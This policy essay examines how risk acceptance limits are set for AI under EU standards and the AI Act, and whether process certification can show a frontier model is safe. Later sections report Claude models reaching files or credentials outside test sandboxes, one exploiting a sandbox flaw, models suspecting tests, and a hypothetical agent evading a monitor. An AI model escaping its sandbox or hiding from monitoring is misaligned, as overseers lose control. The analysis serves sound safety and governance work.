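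**Minimum endogenous mortality** is a German railway principle that limits how many deaths a new technology may add. Its reference point is the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group in rich countries, which the method puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. The method assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each a twentieth of that rate:

(2 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 20 = 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

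The triage tool causes 2/1,000 × 1/50 = 4 deaths per 100,000 visits. If the average person visits an emergency department once in five years, the tool adds 0.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year and passes. With one visit every three years, it adds 1.3 and fails. The method works better for trains, which create the danger themselves, than for triage, where patients arrive already in danger. It also ignores the lives the tool saves.

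The fourth method is to compare the product with the **state of the art**. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC define this as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time. According to a note, this means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If rival tools miss 1 patient in 1,000, a provider will struggle to defend a limit of 5 in 1,000. The acceptable limit becomes stricter as products improve, which is attractive in AI. However, the method gives little guidance for the first product of its kind, and it sets a low bar if all the rival products are mediocre.

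These methods give different answers for the same tool, and the answers depend on which hospital, visiting rate or rival product the provider picks. A provider that can choose its method after seeing its results will usually find one that it passes. JTC 21 could restrict that choice by specifying which method applies to which kind of harm, without setting any numbers. Sector rules could go further and set numbers. Regulators have published an indicative numerical target for automated vehicles.

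### Same product, different verdicts

Suppose two providers sell this same triage tool under different names. One has decided to accept at most 1 miss in 1,000 patients, and the other up to 5.

| | Strict provider | Lenient provider |
|---|---|---|
| Own limit | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Measured residual miss rate | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Patients missed per 100,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Patients the limit would allow it to miss | 100 | 500 |
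| Does the product meet the limit? | No | Yes |

An assessor has to object to the strict provider's file because the residual risk is twice what the company said it would accept. The company can improve the tool or revisit its limit, since the draft provides for updating criteria. If it revisits the limit, the assessor should ask what has changed apart from the test result. Failing the test is a poor reason for a new criterion, and the Act's rule on defining thresholds beforehand supports an objection on that ground.

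An assessor can ask the lenient provider how it arrived at 5. The company may have no policy or evidence behind the number, or it may not have said whether the limit applies to all patients or only to those who turn out to be seriously ill. The assessor can also ask why the company would tolerate more than twice as many misses as its own tool produces, since the tool's performance suggests that the state of the art is already better than 5. The company might reply that it needs a margin because some hospitals have older equipment. If it documents that answer and supports it with data, the assessor has little left to challenge. The standard specifies no acceptable level, so the assessor can't record a non-conformity just because they think 5 is too many.

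The assessor can also argue from the Act that both providers may have to add the nurse's second check or use a better model, whatever limits they set, if doing so is feasible and would halve the misses. Even so, the provider that set the stricter limit has a harder time with its auditor. A provider that understands this will be tempted to document a lenient limit while privately aiming for a stricter one, and the file will then be a less reliable record of what the provider considers safe.

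### Should the provider set the limit?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to providers. They know better than a committee in Brussels what the tool does, which hospitals buy it and how nurses react to its advice. Those details matter because a limit that suits a city hospital with a specialist on every floor could be too lax for a rural clinic. Providers also have a financial reason to choose the limit carefully, since they can be liable for harm their products cause. A revised EU directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case.

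But the liability argument depends on injured people suing, and in triage they often won't. A patient who dies after three hours in a waiting room might have died anyway. The family may never learn that software ranked him, and if they do, they may well blame the hospital. The software provider saves money on every safeguard that a lenient limit makes unnecessary, while the patients, who bear the harm, have no say in the limit. Developers of frontier models are in a similar position when they set their own acceptance criteria.

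Following Guide 51, the CEN-CENELEC draft defines acceptable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The provider is therefore supposed to apply society's values rather than its own appetite for risk. It could consult the people affected, but it still makes the decision. The draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, describes it as useful when defining criteria, and mentions advocacy groups and independent experts as possible representatives of those people. In a chapter on the AI Act, Mantelero (2025) criticises the EU's move away from an approach centred on whether AI is acceptable to the communities that will live with it, and calls for better-defined criteria for assessing its impact on fundamental rights.

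The provider's knowledge of its system seems a good enough reason to let it propose a limit. It doesn't justify letting the provider make the final decision too, since a regulator or a hospital could review the proposal using the same data. Companies rarely publish their risk files, so it is hard to know how lenient their limits are in practice. If buyers could see that one company accepts 1 miss in 1,000 and another accepts 5, they would at least know which questions to ask.

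### Rights don't have an acceptable rate

Multiplying probability by severity assumes that someone can count the harm, so the method works less well for risks to fundamental rights, which the draft also covers. FRA (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, cites AI systems that help decide who receives public benefits or asylum. It isn't obvious what "2 in 1,000" would measure in an asylum system, or how to rate the severity of a wrongful refusal on a scale that also has to cover privacy breaches.

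CEN-CENELEC clearly saw that severity is hard to quantify, since a note to the draft's definition of the term states that it doesn't imply a numerical measure. Interference with a right doesn't require damage. Reading a person's private data without her consent interferes with her privacy even if nothing else happens to her, and covert surveillance does so even if she never finds out. Counting complaints would therefore miss much of the harm.

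The draft also separates absolute rights from qualified ones. No one may limit an absolute right, such as the right to be free from torture and degrading treatment, under any circumstances. A provider therefore can't accept even one case of degrading treatment in 10,000. The only lawful limit is zero, which no test can demonstrate. Qualified rights, such as privacy, can be limited, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any interference to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the core of the right intact. Courts apply that test to the facts of each case, and a low frequency doesn't excuse an interference that fails it. It is also odd for a software company to decide which interferences are acceptable, because in a democracy that is mainly the job of parliaments and courts.

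Annex C nevertheless includes a section on establishing acceptance criteria for interferences with rights, so the drafters evidently think providers can usefully specify something in advance. Numbers can serve as evidence here even where they can't serve as limits. Suppose the triage tool misses 6 in 1,000 patients who speak the local language poorly, who make up a tenth of all patients, and about 1.6 in 1,000 of everyone else. The average is still 2, and even the worse figure is only slightly above the lenient provider's limit. But the gap is a strong sign of possible discrimination, and the provider would have to explain it or fix it. Raising the limit to 6 for those patients would make the risk file consistent, but a claimant's lawyer could then use the file as evidence against the provider.

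## What speaks for process requirements when the technology changes quickly?

A company that sets its own limit for acceptable risk has an obvious conflict of interest, but Coglianese and Crum doubt that a regulator or a standards committee could set the limit for most AI. They argue that AI systems and their uses are too varied for one rule, that the systems keep changing after release, that regulators know less about them than developers do, and that the outcomes people care about are hard to measure. They want regulators to replace "guardrails" with "leashes", which would require a firm to look for risks, act on what it finds, check the results and adjust, with outsiders auditing whether it does.

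They use "guardrail" to mean any fixed rule, whether it prescribes a design or a level of performance. Several of their arguments count against only one of these two kinds of rule.

### Which AI do the premises describe?

The premise about variety is clearly true of AI as a whole. Coglianese and Crum compare a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a social media feed that shows a teenager material about suicide, and a hiring algorithm that favours men. No single test could cover all three, but, as with sectors, each use could still have its own test. Coglianese and Crum suggest, for example, that AI-assisted brakes could be given the same test as other brakes.

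They also describe variety inside the systems, such as different network structures, training data and settings. This is a strong argument against design requirements, but it has little force against a performance requirement, because a rule that a tool must flag 95% of melanomas applies however the maker built the network.

Change after release also affects the two kinds of fixed rule differently. A prescribed design can become obsolete when developers find a better one. A performance requirement still works after the product changes if the maker repeats the test, but it works less well when people start using the product for something new. A skin-lesion tool updated every three months is still used to detect melanoma, whereas users can find new uses for a chatbot overnight, without any update.

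The premise that regulators know less than developers probably holds for nearly all AI. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a seemingly sensible ban on using race as a variable. A model can still pick up race from zip codes, and the ban could stop developers from finding and fixing the problem. But judging a firm's own risk analysis takes expertise too. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report on meat plants by the General Accounting Office, which audits US federal agencies. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but they typically lacked the training to evaluate the plants' food safety plans.

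In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese observes that voluntary guidelines tend to call for AI that is "fair", "safe" and "explainable" without making those words measurable. The essay also raises the separate question of how safe is safe enough. Process rules leave the firm to decide both how to measure these qualities and how much safety is enough.

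Some outcomes can be measured, but the results arrive too late to stop a product's release. Meat processors sometimes have to ship before the laboratory results come back. The effect of a social media feed on teenagers' mental health may take years to show. Skin-lesion tools are easier to assess in time, since a laboratory can test them before sale on photographs of moles that doctors have already biopsied.

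Coglianese and Lazer's earlier theory supports process rules in fewer cases than the leash metaphor suggests. In that theory, the choice of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure the outcome and how similar the firms and their technology are. A performance rule is workable when measuring is cheap, even if firms differ, and a design rule is workable when firms are alike and the technology is stable. The case for process rules is strongest when measuring is expensive and firms differ. By that test, a skin-lesion tool is a candidate for a performance requirement, but a general-purpose model mostly isn't.

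### Models with many functions

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, apply the argument to general-purpose models, which they compare to a Swiss army knife. Suppose a restaurant uses a language model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could test how often the model gets the order right. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies, that test doesn't measure whether the answers are safe. Performance standards deal with problems already identified, and nobody can list in advance every problem a general-purpose model might cause. The developer is better placed than the regulator to watch how people use the model. Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" this much variety.

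They do allow for performance standards when a company builds a general-purpose model into a product that does one job, such as checking legal citations. Whether a performance standard is suitable depends on how many jobs the product does, whatever kind of model it uses.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that tests of a general-purpose model will be incomplete, not that they are useless. The chapter mentions that airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins, and they do so without a list of everything a knife can do. Coglianese and Crum also accept a few targeted rules alongside the leash. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to offer crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. Their argument therefore supports process requirements as the basis for regulating general-purpose models, with specific rules for dangers that people already understand.

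### Evidence from chemicals, food and factories

The best evidence on process rules comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws requiring factories to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under these laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws cut their total pounds of toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

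The plants didn't volunteer, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified firms. But the states chose to pass the laws, and a state that is keen on pollution planning may also press polluters in other ways. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes and also finds that such policies can affect releases. Both studies rely on figures that plants report themselves. The second study warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

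Massachusetts had one of the milder laws, which required firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified. This is encouraging, but the survey can't show how many would have done so without the law.

In food safety, Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which linked the US hazard-analysis rule for juice to a fall in illness. The rule was compulsory, so processors didn't choose whether to adopt it. But it also requires treatment that cuts the relevant microbes 100,000-fold, a performance requirement, so the fall can't be attributed to hazard analysis alone. The Department of Agriculture similarly added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its hazard-analysis rule for meat, although a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the *Salmonella*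 limits exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant.

The closest parallel to voluntary AI certification is ISO 9001, the quality standard that shares a template with ISO/IEC 42001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters of ISO 9001 were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster than similar companies without it. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. These companies chose to seek certification, and companies that are already well run may be more likely to do so. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Also, ISO 9001 is about product quality, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising.

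These results suggest that a compulsory process rule can reduce harm, but the evidence for voluntary certification is weaker. They don't show that process rules work better than performance rules. Bennear compared plants under a planning law with plants that had none, so the study estimates what such a law adds to existing pollution controls, not what would happen if it replaced a limit on emissions. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubted that the benefits would be large or reliable enough for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese's case for making them the basis of AI regulation therefore depends heavily on the alternatives being worse for AI than for pollution.

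### Setting the outcome and leaving the method open

Castro (2023) takes the opposite view in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about rules slowing AI down. The report's second principle is "Regulate performance, not process". Castro would have lenders validate that their credit-scoring models assess risk accurately for every legally protected group, instead of telling them to train the models on diverse data. Like other performance requirements, this rule would give lenders flexibility, and they couldn't satisfy it just by completing a checklist.

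Castro responds to the variety of AI by proposing separate rules for each sector. Like Coglianese and Crum, Castro compares AI to knives, but points out that hospitals, kitchens and factories each have their own knife rules. This is a good reply for products with one job, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that people use in all three places.

The lending rule is also less of a performance requirement than it looks, because it requires companies to validate a model but doesn't specify how accurate the model must be. To make it fully one, someone would have to set a limit, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points between the error rates for different groups. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much unequal treatment to tolerate, and process standards leave that kind of decision to the company.

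In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) want governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Clark worked at Anthropic. They complain that the draft AI Act required companies to manage risk without any political decision about the acceptable level. Technical committees would set that level instead, although voters can't hold them to account.

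Under their proposal, a government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulator would write detailed rules, monitor the cars, perhaps using AI, and penalise violations. If its clients had too many accidents, the government could suspend or revoke its licence. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licences would keep them from competing by being lenient.

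With private regulators, specialists could change the methods quickly while elected governments kept control of the goal. A government might also find it easier to watch 5 or 10 private regulators than 1,000 companies. But the government still needs an outcome it can measure. Hadfield and Clark would let governments use principles, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate, as well as numbers, and that brings back the vagueness they criticise. They also acknowledge that a market with two or three developers is too small to support several competing regulators. Most worryingly, a private regulator wants to keep its clients. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

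Some US states have begun to build the private half of this scheme. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations" that assess AI risks. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods, and developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no outcomes for AI systems to achieve. Connecticut's pilot programme is closer to the proposal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

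### Do process rules age more slowly?

In their chapter, Coglianese and Crum claim that management-based regulation can prevent the "regulatory decay" they expect of design and performance rules. Numbers in a rule do go out of date, while a duty to "identify foreseeable risks" will probably still make sense in fifty years. But a duty to "make the product safe" will too, and that is a performance goal. Both duties last because they are vague, which also makes them hard to enforce.

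More specific process rules also become outdated. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts law, which asks firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies and procedures, with a federal rule on chemical accidents that lists eight matters a firm's operating procedures must cover and requires refresher training at least every three years. Inspectors can enforce the federal rule more easily. The US workplace safety regulator likewise requires chemical firms to audit their compliance every three years. That may suit a chemical plant, but an AI developer could release several generations of models between audits. Tying the duty to an event helps. US guidance under an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded directed federal agencies to test their AI at least once a year and after any significant modification.

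Meat inspection shows how long the law can keep requiring an outdated activity. US law from the early twentieth century put government inspectors in meat plants, where they checked carcasses by sight and smell. This "poke and sniff" method is poor at detecting microbes. The Department of Agriculture added hazard analysis only in 1996, and inspectors still had to examine carcasses the old way when Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003. The duty fell on inspectors, not firms, but a standard that prescribes today's methods of testing AI could also keep requiring them after they are outdated.

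### Small firms, paperwork and audits

The cost of a management system doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. If setting one up costs a hypothetical €50,000, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million and 0.005% for one with sales of €1 billion. Castro opposes exempting small firms because their products can hurt people too, and would instead reduce the burden for all firms. The AI Act lets providers scale their quality systems to their size. Performance tests aren't cheap either, but a small firm with a good product might prefer paying for one test to maintaining a risk file for years.

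The more serious worry is that firms will do the paperwork without looking hard for risks. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a simple model. A firm pays a cost *C* to plan, and only then learns the payoff *M* from carrying out the plan. Left alone, it will plan if the expected payoff E(*M*) is greater than *C*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning uncovers a saving of $1 million:

E(*M*) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

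The firm will plan if that costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it uncovers a hazard that the regulator will make it fix for $2 million, with no benefit to the firm:

E(*M*) = $100,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for problems. If the regulator makes planning compulsory, the firm has a reason to plan badly or hide what it finds. An AI developer has the same incentive when a thorough search for dangerous behaviour could delay a launch by months.

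Enforcement can make honest analysis cheaper for a firm than sloppy analysis. If a sloppy analysis saves a firm $100,000 and auditors catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1 million for honest work to be cheaper. Coglianese and Crum, who defend process rules, call for audits by regulators or outside firms, with access to information about how the developer trained and tested its system, and for closer supervision of developers with a bad record. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have recommended more night-time testing before a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018. That is possible, though a compulsory test in the dark might have done the same.

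Audits may still lose their rigour. The Regulatory Review essay concedes that the long-term evidence for process rules is less clear and that they can turn into rote paperwork. Coglianese's remedy is regulators who can judge the quality of a firm's risk management and keep pressure on the firm. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that regulators know less than developers, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough of the engineers they would need. The two positions are compatible if finding flaws in a developer's analysis takes less knowledge than writing rules for a whole industry. That is plausible for a general-purpose model, but a regulator who can tell a good risk analysis of a skin-lesion tool from a bad one probably also knows enough to set a pass mark for the tool.

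## Can conformity with a process standard show that a frontier model is safe?

Process requirements suit general-purpose models better than they suit a skin-lesion tool, because nobody can list everything such a model might do. It is then tempting to treat a certificate as evidence that a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, is safe. Anyone who does so relies on two premises:

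1. The developer follows the process in the standard.
2. Developers that follow this process reliably produce safe models.

If a developer follows a process, and companies that follow that process rarely end up with a dangerous product, then the developer's latest model is probably safe. But an audit supports only the first claim, because the second takes a track record of how those companies' products turned out.

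Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that practitioners in mature industries understand the limits of their usual safety measures from long experience of using them.

A clean safety record is stronger evidence when it covers more products. Suppose a process has yielded 3,000 products and none has turned out to be dangerous. If *p* is the long-run share of its products that are dangerous, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.1%, so *p* is probably smaller than that. A frontier developer might have released 12 models, and 12 clean releases would show only that *p* is probably below 22%. The calculation also assumes that all the products came from the same process and that someone would have noticed a dangerous one. But frontier developers change their methods between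 models and build each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

### The certified breast implants

Sometimes an audit doesn't even establish that a company follows its process. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required PIP to have the implants assessed by a notified body, a certification body that a member state has named to the European Commission as competent to do such assessments. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm, which had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design file and keep checking that PIP followed the system.

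TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, and PIP passed them all. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, write that TÜV announced every visit, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records. Around 2000, PIP's managers started filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. They kept the purchases out of the company's records and falsified invoices. By the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so a woman could find out what her implants contained only by having them removed.

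PIP was insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received its implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required of TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

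The German court then ruled against Schmitt in June 2017, finding that TÜV had not breached any duty. A commercial court in Toulon had twice held TÜV liable to other women. A French appeal court reversed the first judgment, and TÜV appealed against the second.

Under the Schmitt ruling, a notified body that had seen no warning signs could have met every legal requirement without ever looking at an implant. A laboratory could have found the problem quickly. If a third of PIP's implants contained industrial gel, for example, testing ten at random would have caught at least one with a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which replaced the old directive, required notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples.

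PIP is an extreme case because its managers lied. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that certification isn't designed to detect fraud. It depends on companies being willing to follow the rules. An honest frontier developer could follow every clause of a standard and still release a dangerous model because the required process failed to find the danger. But some of the conditions at PIP do exist in AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined what it would examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

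### Standards written for narrower systems

Ziosi and colleagues list the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management for frontier AI. They observe that existing AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mostly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models.

A risk analysis has to start by stating the product's intended use, and this is the first difficulty. The maker of a triage tool can do it in a sentence. A frontier model has no single intended use, and other companies adapt it and build it into their own products, so it isn't clear where the developer's analysis should stop. A developer can also sell one model in different forms, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while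 organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Evidence that criminals can't get hacking help from Fable therefore wouldn't apply to Mythos.

Finding out how the model could fail is harder still. In a chemical plant, engineers can take each part of the process and ask what happens if there is more flow than intended, or less, or none. That works because the plant is bounded and fairly predictable. AI developers can consult databases of past incidents, but these rely heavily on voluntary reports and may overrepresent incidents that attracted attention. They also can't include kinds of accidents that haven't happened yet. The safeguards are new too. For example, developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which suppresses it in most situations, but users can recover it by training the model a little further.

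Likelihood estimates are weakest for rare, severe harms. The triage company could count 15 misses in 5,000 patients, but developers have no such data on AI-assisted pandemics. They can break such a scenario into steps and ask experts how likely each one is, but the errors multiply. If a scenario has five steps and the experts' estimate for each is too low by a factor of three, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. An auditor can confirm that the estimate is in the risk file and that the developer followed its method, but will struggle to tell whether the estimate is even roughly correct.

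Developers can control some of this. Ziosi and colleagues classify the failure to consider foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming in implementation, and a process standard could help address it by requiring developers to list misuse scenarios.

### What frontier developers promise to do

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It rated each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more reviewed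 all the scores for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
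| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk it hadn't already identified, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and it came from SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, which had also helped write the framework of third-placed G42. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers assessed. More importantly, the researchers scored what companies wrote, and companies can do more or less than they write. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The researchers also did not judge whether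 a promised procedure was adequate, so a company could score well for setting a threshold that was far too high.

A framework's wording affects what an audit could establish. Many frameworks include phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company can comply with such a clause by briefly considering a pause and then continuing development. Auditing a developer against its own framework will therefore reveal little if the framework contains few firm commitments. Developers also have a reason to avoid firm commitments, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework.

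### Two models from one company

A certificate for a management system covers the organisation, but models from the same organisation can behave very differently. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes Anthropic's tests of AI agents in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

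If an auditor had certified Anthropic's management system throughout, the certificate would have been the same for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A customer could not have learned from it that one model crossed the boundary about 12 times as often as the other.

The figures don't show whether Anthropic's processes were good or bad. Perhaps the company noticed the problem in Mythos 5 and fixed it, which is what a management system is for. The figures also don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests tempted them to misbehave. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested, so the real improvement could be smaller than it looks.

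The result also depends on what the testers count. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe an Anthropic evaluation of this type, possibly the same one. They found that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple changes to how a customer sets up the agent, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. So even a good product test measures a model in a particular set-up, and a customer who changes it may get a different result.

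### In defence of process evidence

Defenders of process standards can accept most of this and reply that a sound process is necessary but not sufficient for safety. It isn't strictly necessary, since a careless developer could release a safe model by luck, but nobody would then have good grounds for believing the model was safe. A failed audit is therefore more informative than a passed one. For example, if a developer can't say who decides whether to release a model, customers have good reason to distrust its other assurances.

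A better reply is that following a process produces the evidence needed to judge the product. Anthropic now runs the Siren evaluation on new Claude models before release and uses the results to decide what to fix. A rule that every new model be tested this way before release is a process requirement, but the result is a measurement of the model. Without such a routine, there would be no figures for comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2. A certificate of conformity doesn't contain those figures, so outsiders benefit only if the developer discloses them.

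Product tests also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may underestimate what a model can do by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have. Most tests examine one model alone, although companies increasingly let several work together. Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. While testing Mythos 5.1, a partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

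But gaps in product tests don't make process evidence any stronger. An audit can't reveal a dangerous ability that the tests missed. It can, however, check things that a test of the model doesn't cover, such as whether the developer released the version it tested and whether anybody responds to alerts at night.

### Safety cases

A safety case can use both kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in several other industries already write them. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues list three usual lines of argument: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

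Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent will rarely do anything outside its sandbox without someone noticing. The agent carries out a million tasks a year, and the company has three test results, all invented here:

- The sandbox has a usable gap in 1 task out of 1,000.
- When there is a gap, the agent uses it in 3% of cases.
- An automated monitor misses 10% of such incidents.

The expected number of unnoticed incidents is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 a year. People still have to decide whether 3 is acceptable, but they now have a specific number to debate.

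The calculation depends on facts that none of the tests established, including that the monitor is running on every task. Suppose an auditor discovers that the company has switched it off for a tenth of tasks to save money. Of the 30 incidents expected each year, 3 now happen with no monitor, and the monitor misses 2.7 of the other 27. The total is 5.7, nearly twice the original figure, although the model and its test scores are the same. Checking such facts is a more useful job for a process audit than supporting an impression that the company is responsible.

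The multiplication is also valid only if the monitor is equally good at catching every incident. If the agent tends to leave the sandbox in situations where it is best at hiding that it has left, the true figure could be much higher.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case in form. Its chapter on misaligned models, which covers Mythos 5, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. The chapter also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore dispute a particular claim instead of the company's general trustworthiness.

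Laying out an argument doesn't settle how strong it has to be. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newer models, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that the company's risk assessments still come down to "vibes" and asks what biology test result would have changed its conclusion.

Ziosi and colleagues have a more basic doubt about safety cases, which come from mature technologies and are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that its writers never thought of, and a long, well-organised document may make readers feel safer than they should. This seems right, and it counts most against broad claims such as "this model won't cause a catastrophe". The claim about the coding agent is narrow enough to check, because the company could compare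 its prediction of three incidents with what investigators later find in the logs.

A standard could require developers to write safety cases. If it required nothing more, this would still be a process requirement, and an auditor would have to pass a developer whose case was badly argued. For the certificate to be evidence about the model, the standard would also have to state the claim the case must establish, and someone independent of the developer would have to judge whether the evidence establishes it.

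## Can a standard fix how performance is measured without fixing a pass mark?

Yes, and several already do. A measurement standard fixes how to test a property and report the result, and leaves others to decide what result is good enough. Testing to such a standard produces figures about the product, which a process certificate lacks. The committee writing the standard does not have to agree on how many missed cancers people should tolerate, but it will have much of the same argument when it chooses what to measure.

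### Useless and 99% accurate

Suppose 1,000 people photograph a mole and 10 of them have melanoma. A program that flags nobody is right about the 990 people without melanoma and wrong about the other 10. Its accuracy (the share of its answers that are correct) is 99%, but its sensitivity (the share of melanoma cases it finds) is zero.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a real skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

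The next table adds two invented tools that do find cancers. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a tool leaves unflagged.

| | Cancers found, of 10 | Healthy people flagged, of 990 | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool A | 6 | 20 | 97.6% | 60% | 98.0% |
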